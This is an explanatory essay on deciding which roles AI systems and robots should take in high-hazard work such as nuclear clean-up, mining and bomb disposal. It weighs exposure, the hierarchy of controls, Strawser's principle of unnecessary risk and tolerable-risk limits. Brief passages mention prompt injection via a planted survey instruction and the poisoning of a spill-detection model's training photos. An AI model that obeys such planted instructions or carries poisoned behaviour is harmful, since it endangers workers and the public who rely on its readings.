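# Deciding Which Roles AI Systems Should Take in High-Hazard Settings

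## What does it mean to give an AI system a role in a high-hazard setting?

High-hazard settings are workplaces where people work close to something that can kill them, or where one mistake can hurt many people at once. Nuclear plants, mines, chemical works, power grids, emergency services and armed forces all involve such work, and the organisations that run them have used machines for decades to keep people away from it. They can now also use artificial intelligence (AI). CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, defines AI as technologies that learn from data or experience to do work that would otherwise require human intelligence.

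An organisation considering such a system has to decide which jobs to give it and on what terms, with little experience to draw on. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) spent seven months working through possible uses of AI with plant operators and other regulators. Its report on the project, *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), records only limited examples of AI in live operation at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions.

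### Hazard, exposure, risk, role, autonomy

One job in a high-hazard setting is inspecting a contaminated room. At Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England where much of the work is now clean-up, staff wipe surfaces with circular paper filters to monitor radiation. They take hundreds of these swabs a day, according to *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* (2026), a news story on the UK government's website.

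The radioactive dust in the room is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. The physics of radioactive decay could also be called the hazard, but naming the dust is more useful because a site can remove it. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses similar reasoning about flammable stores. It treats the storage as the hazard because that leads to things a site can do, such as storing less, storing something safer, or storing it better.

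Exposure is how much, how often and for how long someone or something is within reach of the hazard. Suppose an inspector spends fifteen minutes in the room a hundred times a year, for a total of 25 hours. If a robot takes over half the visits, the hazard stays the same but the inspector's exposure falls to 12.5 hours a year.

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, usually by multiplying them. Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, gives this formula in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) but warns that the result depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as the quality of the training data and how people will actually use the tool. Very different risks can also have the same product. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person and a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand people both come to 0.001 expected deaths, but the second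 outcome would be a disaster and may harm people who never agreed to the risk. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) adds two factors from climate research, vulnerability and response. The same dust poses more risk to an inspector with damaged lungs, and less to one whose colleagues decontaminate him quickly.

A role is a defined task together with its access, authority and autonomy. In the room example, the inspector's task might be to find spills. Access covers the door, the camera feed and perhaps the site's computer network. Authority determines whether the inspector may only report a spill or may also order a clean-up or shut a ventilation valve. Autonomy is how far a system decides and acts without a person approving each step. Assigning a role does not transfer legal responsibility. ONR holds that the site's operator remains legally accountable even where it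 delegates some of the governance to its suppliers.

### Why approval attaches to the role

A site could use two copies of the same image-recognition model in different roles. The first copy marks possible spills in photographs of a room, and a radiation specialist looks at the photographs before anyone acts. The second controls the ventilation valve and shuts it whenever it detects a spill. A false alarm from the first copy would take the specialist a minute to dismiss, but the same false alarm from the second could cut the airflow to people working next door. The site could reasonably accept the first role and refuse the second, even though the models are identical.

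CNSC, ONR and NRC plot this on a chart whose axes are the significance of a failure and the amount of autonomy. When a failure would be serious but someone can check the output first, as when AI helps to design or maintain a safety system, the regulators want a robust checking process. When nobody could check in time, as with AI-optimised control and protection, they want either the AI to work properly or a more robust system to contain its failures. They add that the chart does not show how to quantify the risk.

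Moving a model can therefore undo the case for it. The three regulators give the example of a vision system that watches for fire in an auxiliary building with no safety function. Its owner may want to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, but the new room has its own operating conditions, which may lie outside anything the developers trained or tested for. ONR came to a similar view of the uses it examined. It found no fundamental reason why they would be incompatible with existing regulation, and said that whether they could meet safety requirements would depend on detailed design, context and assurance. (ONR had limited information and did not offer this as a formal regulatory position.)

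An AI system that acts only as an adviser, without operating any controls, can still affect safety. In another of the three regulators' examples, an AI system studies maintenance data from a reactor's turbine plant and recommends doing less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, the reactor shuts down after it, and the reactor's safety systems have to act more often than they should.

Habli explains why certifying a general-purpose model once for every site fails, even though it would be cheaper. Developers of these models often avoid stating a purpose or context, and without one nobody can list the hazardous outputs or estimate how likely they are. The organisations that deploy the models usually can't fill this gap because they lack the necessary access to the model and its training data. A broad label such as "nuclear inspection" does not help much either, because it covers both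 the adviser and the valve operator. Novelli and colleagues criticised a draft of the European Union's AI Act for sorting systems largely by technology and area of application, and argued for assessing concrete scenarios.

The model still matters. If several reactors use the same one, a single flaw can affect all of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. An upgrade or a gradual change in the incoming data can also invalidate earlier evidence, although ONR does not think every change requires full revalidation. A site approves a particular version in a particular role, and a material change to either means the approval has to be reconsidered.

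### Three kinds of machine

News about "robots" in dangerous places tends to run together machines that need quite different evidence.

A remotely operated robot does what a person steers it to do. In the Sellafield trial, an operator moved a hand controller and software turned the movements into real-time commands for the arm of Spot, a four-legged robot built by Boston Dynamics. The arm swabbed a surface and picked up blue chalk that stood in for contamination. Sellafield Ltd also describes operators steering a robot on the site from a science park in Whitehaven. The company now plans to move its four-legged robots from trials into routine use, according to *How robot dogs are helping to clean up Sellafield* (2026), an article from the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing. This work is decent evidence that a machine can go where people would rather not, but the swabbing trial is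 not evidence about an AI system's judgement, because a person guided the swab.

Conventional automation follows rules that engineers fixed in advance. A reactor protection system acts when a measurement passes a set limit. In the contaminated room, the equivalent is an alarm that sounds above a given radiation level. Nobody approves each action, so even this alarm has some autonomy on the definition above. CNSC, ONR and NRC use the word more narrowly, for systems that can respond to situations nobody programmed them for. An advantage of fixed rules is that people can know them. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits and readily see when one malfunctions.

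The three regulators use "AI system" to mean a system that learned its behaviour from data. ONR describes the common "supervised" form in two stages. First, an algorithm works through examples that people have labelled, say photographs marked "spill" or "no spill", and adjusts itself until it captures the relationship between picture and label. Then it applies that relationship to new photographs. Because no engineer wrote a rule for what a spill looks like, there is no rule to inspect when the system misses one. ONR's project covered two uses of this kind, reading X-ray images of welds and characterising nuclear waste, which includes separating intermediate-level from low-level items.

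A language-model agent is a more recent and much less confined kind of AI system. It is built around a large language model, which learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Software connects the model to tools and runs it in a loop. The agent receives a goal, chooses an action such as opening a file or sending a command, reads the result and chooses again. Such an agent could read last year's surveys of the room, pick the surfaces to swab, dispatch the robot and draft the permit for the next human entry. It could also follow a hostile instruction planted in one of those surveys, an attack known as prompt injection. Each additional tool gives the agent more access, which changes its role even if the model stays the same.

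Good results with narrow systems do not transfer well to agents. Both of ONR's uses involved models that perform a single task and do not keep learning after deployment. ONR points out that a person can check a defect marked on an X-ray more easily than the output of a general-purpose generative system.

One robot can combine all these kinds. Spot might walk under an operator's control, stop at a fixed radiation threshold and pass its photographs to a learned model. Anyone applying to "use Spot" has to state which part makes each decision.

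### Being exposed to a hazard and being able to release it

In some roles, such as bomb disposal, the hazard threatens whoever does the work. This is also true of content moderators and police analysts who read traumatic material, since harm can be mental as well as physical. OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, includes both kinds in its risk definitions. In other roles, a mistake exposes other people to the hazard. A reactor operator is fairly well protected in a control room but can hurt people far outside it. The same is largely true of someone who controls a weapon from a distance.

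The process industries draw a related distinction. CCPS's *What is “Process Safety”?* (2008), a bulletin for plant workers from the chemical engineers' Center for Chemical Process Safety, separates personal hazards such as slips and falls, which usually hurt one worker at a time, from process hazards such as fires, explosions and toxic releases, which can hurt many workers and the public. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Managing Process Safety* (2025) lists management's failure to tell them apart as a factor common to many process accidents. At BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, a distillation tower flooded during a restart, and the explosions killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. According to HPOG's *Occupational safety vs process safety*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, investigators named a focus on occupational safety among the main reasons. A company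 could repeat that error with AI by counting the injuries its machines prevent and overlooking the process accidents they could cause.

The case for using a machine is strong when the danger is to the worker. If a bomb-disposal robot fails on an empty street, the loss may be one robot, so even a machine somewhat clumsier than a technician can reduce total harm. That argument mostly doesn't apply when the main danger is a release of hazardous material. Taking the operator out of the control room barely reduces the operator's exposure, and any extra mistakes the machine makes endanger other people.

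Giving AI this kind of power is doubtful but not ruled out, since fixed-rule protection systems have long held it over reactors. Those systems are simple enough for engineers to analyse how they fail, but CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. They judged that in some applications the consequences of failure may be so high that using AI would be very hard to justify. Better methods could provide the missing evidence and reduce the doubt.

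Many roles are of both kinds. The inspector in the contaminated room breathes the dust, and if he misses a leak, his neighbours may breathe it too. A moderator suffers from reading threats all day, and someone else suffers if she overlooks a real one. The glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which operators handle nuclear material through built-in gloves, shows how a site might weigh the two risks. *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (Mulvana et al., 2024) describes work on a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) for an AI-equipped robotic glovebox meant to keep operators away from high-risk areas. The robot works right against the barrier that protects everyone outside. The three regulators think the risk of an AI system damaging that barrier may be negligible compared with the radiation dose it spares operators, but they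 also advise designers to plan for recovery from failure.

### Whose risk counts

Habli asks of any acceptable risk, acceptable to whom? For a robot in the contaminated room the answer takes in several groups.

- The worker whom the machine replaces gains most, in avoided dose. If the site still expects that worker to step in when the machine fails, lost practice becomes a risk of its own.
- Colleagues share corridors with the robot and act on its readings. A false "clean" sends them in without protection.
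- Maintenance and rescue crews inherit some of the exposure. Spot wore a protective suit on its first job in a highly contaminated area, as Sellafield Ltd's *Robotics in the spot light* describes, and somebody has to deal with such a suit afterwards. Suppose the robot makes all hundred of the year's visits and gets stuck on two, and each time two people need an hour inside to fetch it. Four of the 25 person-hours saved have come back.
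- The public bears the consequences of a leak that the inspection missed. People outside the fence have the least say in the decision.
- The AI system itself may belong on the list. Damage to a robot already counts as loss of property. Whether an AI system could be harmed in its own right depends on whether things can go well or badly for it, which nobody has settled.

Most of these harms would be accidents, but Habli separates accidents from malicious harm, which is a matter of security. Capture occurs when an adversary gains control of a worker or machine through seizure, theft, hijacking, coercion, bribery or persuasion. For example, a gang might threaten an inspector's family until he reports a room clean. Similarly, an attacker might tamper with the photographs a model learns from so that it misses the spills the attacker wants to hide.

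## When should a machine take a person's place in danger?

The clearest reason to send a machine is that the place can injure or kill whoever goes in. Radiation also does slower harm as doses build up, and legal limits can force a worker to leave an area long before the job is done. At Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese nuclear plant that melted down in March 2011, the floor around the No. 2 reactor's fuel pool still measures as much as 3 to 5 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) an hour, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). The Japan Atomic Energy Agency gives the legal limits for workers as 50 millisieverts in one year and 100 in five. At 5 millisieverts an hour, a worker would reach the one-year limit in ten hours, and could average only four hours a year under the five-year limit.

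Danger also makes people worse at the job. Manila Bulletin's *Nervous and rushed* describes how workers at the same reactor prepared a robot to fetch a sample of melted fuel. Their full-face masks cut their vision and made breathing hard, and three layers of gloves made their fingers clumsy. Although they had rehearsed to keep their exposure short, the five pipes for pushing the robot into the reactor's containment vessel ended up in the wrong order. Workers on an ordinary building site might have fixed the same mistake in a few minutes, but Nuclear Engineering International reported that nobody could rearrange the pipes within the time the radiation limit allowed, so the plant's owner, TEPCO, suspended the attempt.

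Similar reasons apply to work that harms the mind, such as content moderation. But these are all reasons to keep people out of harmful work, and using a machine is only one way to do that.

### Where a machine fits in the hierarchy of controls

Safety specialists rank the ways of dealing with a hazard in a hierarchy of controls. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US government's research institute for workplace safety, lists five levels, starting with the one that generally works best. They apply to the contaminated room as follows.

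- Elimination removes the hazard at its source. The site could decontaminate the room, and then nobody would need protection from the dust.
- Substitution swaps the source of the hazard for something safer. NIOSH gives the example of printing with plant-based inks instead of solvent-based ones. A nuclear site might change to a process that sheds less dust.
- Engineering controls stop the hazard from reaching people, for instance with a barrier or better ventilation.
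- Administrative controls change how people work. The site could restrict entry, or rotate inspectors so that no one person spends long inside.
- Personal protective equipment, such as a respirator, comes last because it works only for people who wear it correctly every time.

NIOSH prefers the first three because they control exposure without much human effort.

A robot that inspects the room in the inspector's place is best seen as an engineering control. It doesn't eliminate the hazard, because the dust is still there for the next person who goes in. It isn't substitution in NIOSH's sense either, because it replaces the worker rather than the source of the hazard. Elimination and substitution both rank above engineering controls, so cleaning the room, where possible, is a better option than buying a robot.

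NIOSH also says that a good engineering control blocks the hazard before contact, needs little action from its users and does not make the work harder. A robot that runs for months without anyone entering the room comes close to that. If the robot jams every week, the site again depends on entry rules and respirators to protect whoever frees it.

Some AI systems belong lower in the hierarchy of controls. Software that schedules inspections so that people spend less time in the room is an administrative control, and it protects them only if they keep to the schedule.

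The most useful habit to take from the hierarchy is asking whether the job needs doing. Safety+Health magazine describes a worker who gets hurt while taking a sample. The investigators look into training, protective equipment and the layout of the sampling station, but nobody asks whether the worker needed to take the sample. The same oversight could happen with swabbing. If a fixed detector can provide the information, neither an inspector nor a robot has to go in. Using a robot can even make unnecessary sampling harder to notice, because a site has less reason to cut back once sampling is cheap and easy.

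Old sites often have fewer good options for controlling hazards. NIOSH notes that elimination and substitution are easiest while people are still designing a process, and can be the hardest controls to add later. It is too late to redesign a reactor that has melted down, which helps explain why so much nuclear robotics is for clean-up.

### What European law asks of employers

*Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), the basic European law on safety at work, turns similar ideas into duties. Employers must first avoid risks, then evaluate those they cannot avoid, and combat risks at source. They must put measures that protect everyone ahead of those that protect one person at a time. In Britain, *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* repeat the directive's list of principles.

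Two of the principles are directly relevant to machines. Employers must adapt to technical progress, and they must replace the dangerous with the non-dangerous or the less dangerous. Together, these principles suggest that a decision to send a person in is never permanent. If a robot that can do the inspection comes on the market next year, the employer should reconsider.

The directive requires the methods an employer adopts after evaluating the risks to improve the protection of workers, so it does not favour machines for their own sake. A robot that spares one inspector while injuring two mechanics would be hard to defend on that basis. Employers must also consult workers or their representatives when they plan and introduce new technology, and train workers in it. Consultation is useful because the people who do the swabbing know, for example, which doorway has a lip that a robot would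 trip on.

However, the Council of the European Communities' directive does not apply where it inevitably conflicts with the particular character of some public services, such as the armed forces, the police or parts of civil protection. Employers in these services must still ensure safety as far as possible. But these services sometimes order people to risk their lives, so what they may order has to be decided on some other basis.

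### The principle of unnecessary risk

In "Moral Predators" (2010), a defence of remotely piloted aircraft, or drones, Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposed the principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn (2022) quotes in full in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. Under this principle, a person who orders someone else to achieve a good goal must not, other things being equal, expose them to a potentially lethal risk unless taking that risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could. The means must also not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse.

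Strawser argues that a commander has a duty to use a drone instead of a crewed aircraft if the mission is justified, the drone could carry it out as well, and flying by remote control does not stop the pilot from acting justly. Under those conditions, the danger to a pilot in the cockpit achieves nothing. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) adds Strawser's view that drones only extend a long history of moving fighters farther from their enemies.

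The same reasoning applies outside war. A site manager who sends an inspector into a contaminated room also gives an order for a good purpose. But if a robot would find the same leaks, the inspector's exposure serves no purpose and the manager should send the robot. The exposure may be justified if the inspector notices things the robot misses, but not by tradition or pride in the job. A site can therefore partly answer the moral question by testing what a person's presence adds to the result.

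The principle gives less guidance on cost. Nearly every job carries some risk of death, if only from the drive to work, and an employer can nearly always buy a little more safety. The phrase "other things being equal" allows for expense but doesn't specify how much is too much. The answer is easy when the risk is serious and the alternative is cheap, but when the risk is small and the alternative is expensive, the decision also requires the methods for comparing risks.

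#### Moving the risk to other people

One objection is that removing the operator may shift the risk to someone else. Olsthoorn discusses what the sociologist Martin Shaw calls "risk transfer", in which Western militaries protect their own personnel at the expense of local people. In the 1999 Kosovo War, about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody. The ethicist Martin Cook remarked that NATO's bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, where the crews would have been in more danger. The philosopher Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must accept some danger to spare civilians.

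Kosovo was fought with crewed aircraft, and Olsthoorn doubts that the trade-off always holds for drones. Because no one is on board, a drone can fly low and slowly and send back detailed pictures, which should help its operators tell fighters from civilians. Insisting on crewed aircraft might then endanger both the crew and the people below merely to prove the crew's courage. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reach a similar view about autonomous weapons. They argue that the crucial question is whether the technology redistributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons would.

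This objection limits the principle but does not defeat it. Strawser's wording already rules out means that violate justice or make the world worse, and a robot that endangers bystanders may do both. Sites should therefore check who bears the risk once a robot takes over. If the robot misses one in ten of the leaks a person would have caught, the site has moved danger from the inspector to the neighbours.

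#### Making dangerous action easier

The other objection is harder to answer. Strawser's principle takes the goal as given and helps only with the choice of means, but a safer means can change which goals people pursue. McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, observes that remote weapons are especially attractive to democratic leaders who want to use force but have been held back by citizens unwilling to die, or lose their children, for it.

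Olsthoorn shows how this complicates the comparison. A drone may kill fewer civilians than a crewed aircraft would on the same mission. But governments have also used drones where they would never have sent a crew, including for targeted killings in countries with which they were not at war. The alternative in those cases was no strike, and compared with that, the drone causes more civilian deaths. *Predators or plowshares*, by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, extends the worry to whole countries. Each country may gain from pursuing unmanned systems without restraint, yet all could end up worse off than if none had started.

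Civilian organisations face a similar problem. Suppose a chemical company has left a corroded tank alone because opening it by hand would be too dangerous. A robot makes the job possible, so the company goes ahead. Its workers are safe, but if the robot ruptures the tank, people downwind breathe the contents. Comparing the robot with a worker would overstate the robot's benefit, because no worker was going to open that tank.

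Greater readiness to act isn't always bad. A fire chief who can send a machine into a building too dangerous for a crew may save someone who would otherwise have died. Danger to one's own people deters justified missions as well as reckless ones. The fire differs from the tank in who suffers if the machine fails. It is sensible to decide first whether the work should happen at all, counting everyone it could hurt, and only then to choose between a person and a machine. Whether a weapon may ever choose its own targets is a separate question of law and policy.

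### Does the machine need AI?

Showing that a machine should go in does not show that it should contain AI. In the section of their joint paper on engineering principles, CNSC, ONR and NRC recall a rule from existing engineering standards. The technology should suit the job and be as simple as possible, so that engineers can analyse how it fails and leave few kinds of failure undiscovered. The three regulators conclude that AI may be the wrong choice where it would complicate an otherwise straightforward system. (They state that the paper is neither a set of requirements nor guidance.)

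For the contaminated room, a site could consider the simplest option first. A fixed radiation detector might be enough. If the site needs samples from many surfaces, it could use a robot that a person steers, and it could add a fixed rule that stops the robot near fragile equipment. It should add a learned model only if the simpler tools can't do something important, such as spot a hairline crack in thousands of photographs.

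This order affects how much credit AI should get. Suppose a human-steered robot takes over 20 of the 25 hours an inspector spends in the room each year, and adding AI navigation saves one more. The vendor of the complete system can truthfully say that it avoids 21 hours, but the AI accounts for only one. The site has to weigh that hour against every new way the AI can fail.

Steering has limits too. Thick walls can block a radio signal, a delay of a second or two makes delicate work difficult, and some jobs are too large for people to do one movement at a time. Tomorrow's World Today reports that workers at Oldbury, a closed nuclear power station in England, now retrieve and sort debris from old fuel elements in full protective gear, reaching over thick shielding walls with hand-held grippers. One trial replaces this with robotic arms that copy the movements of an operator's hand and let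 the operator feel resistance. A separate £9.5 million project, Auto-SAS, aims to identify and sort mixed waste automatically, with tests expected to begin around mid-2027. A steered arm may well be enough for the first job. The case for automation is stronger in the second, which requires judging a large number of irregular objects, but automation is still unproven there.

"Simplest" also has to mean the simplest option that does the job, and the job includes protecting people. A camera on a rail is simpler than a walking robot, but if technicians must spend a week in a radioactive room installing the rail, the robot may be safer. CNSC, ONR and NRC themselves expect that AI could take over tasks that until now only people could do, and reduce the need to enter hazardous areas.

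Where a site does choose AI, the regulators suggest adding simpler technology to stop unknown failures from causing harm. On a robotic arm, for example, a mechanical stop could keep the gripper away from a containment wall whatever command the model outputs. For an AI adviser in a reactor control room, they describe a gap analysis. The operator collects the existing standards for control rooms and safety software, identifies where they don't apply because of the AI's peculiarities, and adds protection for those gaps, which are fewer in a simpler design.

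### What robots have achieved at nuclear sites

Nuclear sites ought to be good places to measure the benefit of robots. Workers at Fukushima carry personal dosimeters, so a robot's effect on their exposure can be measured. The most convincing study would compare total staff dose per completed job before and after the robot arrived, for a single task such as swabbing a particular building. The total would include doses to the people who carry, clean and repair the robot.

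The published accounts from Sellafield fall well short of that. *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* presents the hand-steered swabbing trial as a sign that people could do such work remotely without losing accuracy or safety, but gives no figures for entries or doses. Chea (2026), in *Hyundai-raised robot dog to spot-check U.K. nuclear facilities*, reports that the site is using the same type of robot, Spot, for remote inspections and laser mapping in areas that are dangerous or hard to enter. Managers can watch live video from elsewhere. According to the report, the robot can stay there for long periods without concerns about exposure. That is surely true of the robot, but the dose that staff have avoided is still unquantified. The Oldbury trials are at the same stage.

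Fukushima offers stronger evidence that robots can do work that people can't. In June 2026, TEPCO began lifting fuel out of the No. 2 reactor's pool with a remote-controlled crane. The pool held 587 spent fuel assemblies and 28 unused ones. TEPCO is moving the unused fuel first because an accident with it would do less harm. It is sensible to introduce any machine on tasks where its early mistakes will matter least.

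Retrieving the melted fuel has gone much more slowly. METI's *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* (2025), from Japan's industry ministry, dates the two successful trial retrievals to 7 November 2024 and 22 April 2025. Together they brought out about 0.9 grams, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*. The device worked like a fishing rod and could reach only a limited area.

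A larger robotic arm went into the reactor on 2 October 2026. IRID (2026), the Japanese research institute that developed it, had worked on the investigation since 2017. The 22-metre arm weighs 4.6 tonnes and has 18 axes of movement. People operate it remotely, and TEPCO had postponed its use four times, according to Yomiuri Shimbun's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026). It will first cut away obstacles with water jets and collect images and three-dimensional data. TEPCO hopes to retrieve several grams of debris in 2027.

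At Fukushima, the highest individual dose among the workers who prepared the debris robot was above the overall average, though far below the five-year limit, according to the Manila Bulletin. Radiation also disabled a camera on the robot, and the camera had to be replaced. Nobody was going to enter the containment vessel to remove the fuel by hand, so the robot did not replace a person there. It made new work possible, and that work exposed the people who serviced the robot, so it is incomplete to say that the robot kept people out. Removing the fuel may well be worth some exposure, but the proper comparison is with leaving it where it is.

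People also steered or controlled all the Fukushima machines, so their use, like the swabbing trial, provides little evidence about replacing an operator's judgement with an AI system's.

### Mines, confined spaces and bomb disposal

The same questions apply to driverless haul trucks, tank robots and bomb-disposal robots, but a useful measurement would look different in each case.

Driverless haul trucks remove drivers from danger, but other people still work on the mine's roads. A mine with no truck drivers will always report no injuries to them, so that figure doesn't show whether the mine is safer. To show that the trucks improved safety, the mine should publish its injuries per million tonnes moved before and after the change, counting everyone who works on or near the haul roads, including mechanics and people in smaller vehicles. Mines may also redraw their traffic rules and fence off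 areas when they bring in the trucks, and the comparison should account for these measures because they could prevent injuries even with human drivers.

Confined spaces, such as tanks and sewers, are dangerous partly because the air may contain too little oxygen or a toxic gas. The benefit of a machine is easier to see here because people who stay out of the space aren't exposed to its air. A company can count the entries it avoided and the hours people would have spent inside, rather than wait years for accident statistics. It mainly needs to subtract the entries people make to free a stuck machine. A permanently installed spray nozzle may clean the tank without a robot, which would put the job higher in the hierarchy of controls and make AI irrelevant.

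Bomb disposal fits Strawser's principle almost perfectly, since a remote-controlled robot can often inspect or disrupt the device while the technician stays at a distance. Deaths are a poor measure of the gain in safety, however, because one unit may have few or none in a decade, and its next bomb may be quite unlike the last. A unit would learn more by recording how often technicians have to approach a live device and how long each approach lasts. It should also record failed robot missions, because if a robot disturbs a device and a technician then has to finish the job, the technician may be worse off than if the robot had not been sent.

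### People whom robots injure

Factories have used robots long enough to show both benefits and dangers. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) cites a German study that linked exposure to robots with a 4% fall in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% fall in disability. It also cites a review of 63 small manufacturers' projects, most of which reduced the physical strains that damage muscles and joints. These benefits were measured, but in ordinary factory work.

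Four studies count robot-related injuries. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched descriptions in the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. Suresh and colleagues searched injury insurance claims in Ohio in a similar way, and three reviewers narrowed 2,399 possible cases to 1,076. Sanders and colleagues, in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), used reports of severe injuries to OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers accidents in Korea that hurt robot operators.

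| Study | Cases counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | Deaths in the United States | 1992–2017 | 41 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Compensation claims in Ohio | 2001–2020 | 1,076 |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | Severe accidents reported to OSHA | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents, 93 injuries |
| *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* | Accidents injuring operators in Korea | 2009–2019 | 369 |

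These totals can't be added or ranked, because each study counts something different. About 85% of the Ohio claims involved only medical care or at most a week off work. They include back strains from lifting robot parts, and in 202 cases the robot had no power. The OSHA reports cover fewer but worse injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures.

None of the totals is a rate, either. Layne found 19 deaths in the first half of the period and 22 in the second, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot probably fell, but we can't tell from worldwide installations how many hours American workers spent near robots. In Ohio, annual claims fell by 51% over twenty years, and Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped. But they did not adjust their count for the number of robots or workers, so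 other changes in the state's factories could also explain part of the fall.

The studies are a weak guide to AI in particular. Most of the deaths in Layne's study appear to have involved traditional industrial robots, and reviewers could identify only 34 of the Ohio claims, about 3%, as involving autonomous or automatic ones. The findings about how people get hurt do still apply to AI.

### People who go in after the machine

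Robots seem to be most dangerous when they stop working as expected and someone comes to find out why. In 24 of the 41 deaths Layne studied, the record mentions maintenance on the robot. Seventeen of those records describe the work, and in twelve the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The share of deaths that mention maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, though some of the rise may be because investigators had room for longer descriptions from 2011.

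The usual way to protect people from a robot is to keep them outside its cage and, before anyone enters, to shut off the power completely and lock it off. Layne recommends this for traditional robots. In a high-hazard setting, this protects people only from the robot. A mechanic who enters a contaminated room to free a robot is still exposed to the contamination after the power is off.

A site can work out roughly how reliable a robot has to be before it reduces exposure at all. Suppose a human visit takes *h* person-hours, setting up the robot for each visit exposes people for *s* person-hours, and each rescue takes *k*. If a share *p* of the robot's visits ends in a rescue, the exposure saved on an average visit is

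*h* − *s* − *pk*.

In the contaminated room, *h* is a quarter of an hour and *k* is two person-hours. If setting up exposes nobody, the robot reduces total exposure as long as fewer than one visit in eight ends in a rescue. If technicians spend six minutes in the dust preparing each visit, *s* is 0.1 and the limit drops to about one in thirteen. A robot that gets stuck on two visits in a hundred is well below either limit, but an early prototype might not be. Measuring exposure in hours also favors the robot, because robots tend to get stuck in awkward places, where rescuers may receive a higher dose per hour than the inspector did.

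Engineers can improve a poor result from the formula by making failures rarer or by making recovery safer, for example by attaching a cable so that people can drag the robot out from the doorway. At Fukushima, workers were to use pipes to push the robot in and pull it back out. No one would have had to enter the vessel to recover it, but people had to stand in the radiation outside to put the pipes in place.

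## How should the risk of using an AI system be compared with the risk of using a person?

Counting hours of exposure is enough if only the people who enter the room are in danger. If a machine can also hurt people who never go in, the site needs a single unit to measure both a technician's dose and a leak into the next street. The usual unit is expected deaths per year, summed over every possible accident.

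The site still has to decide what to compare that number with. Some rules set a maximum risk that applies whether a person or a machine does the job. Others depend on the cost of reducing the risk further, or on how well a person would have done the job. These rules come from different industries and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same machine.

### Fixed limits

Britain's limits grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable for workers and the public. In the document that followed, HSE wrote that he thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and that people had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear regulation.

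The 1992 version of that document divided risks into three regions, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which is for sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals. A risk in the top region is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. A risk in the bottom region is broadly acceptable, and HSE normally asks for no further action to reduce it. An organisation may run a risk in the middle region if it has reduced that risk as low as reasonably practicable. HSE later extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry.

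According to Risktec, a risk consultancy, hazardous industries now generally set the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. They treat a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for either. HSE chose the 1 in 1,000 limit because it was close to the risk that people in the most dangerous jobs already accepted, and did not derive it from a theory of how much risk is fair.

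Railways have another fixed limit, minimum endogenous mortality, which came from Germany and appears in the European railway standard EN 50126. It is based on the death rate of children between 5 and 15, the lowest of any age group, which is 2 in 10,000 a year in the standard. A new transport system must not raise that rate noticeably. In practice, engineers allow it to add 1 death per 100,000 people a year, a twentieth of that rate, because each person lives among many technical systems.

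Limits can also apply to an event instead of a person. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that US nuclear operators have to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year. They compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies in all four commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to prove they meet it. AI developers, by contrast, mostly govern themselves. An operator that installs an AI system in a nuclear plant therefore has a regulator's limit for the plant but none for the model, and has to work out how much of the plant's permitted risk the AI may account for.

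A fixed limit has the great merit that no benefit to other people can justify exceeding it, but it is a poor guide to choosing between a person and a machine. Suppose a robot removes an inspector's risk of 1 in 50,000 but raises the risk to each of a hundred neighbours from almost nothing to 1 in 20,000. The robot has made things much worse, even though every figure is within HSE's limits.

### As low as reasonably practicable

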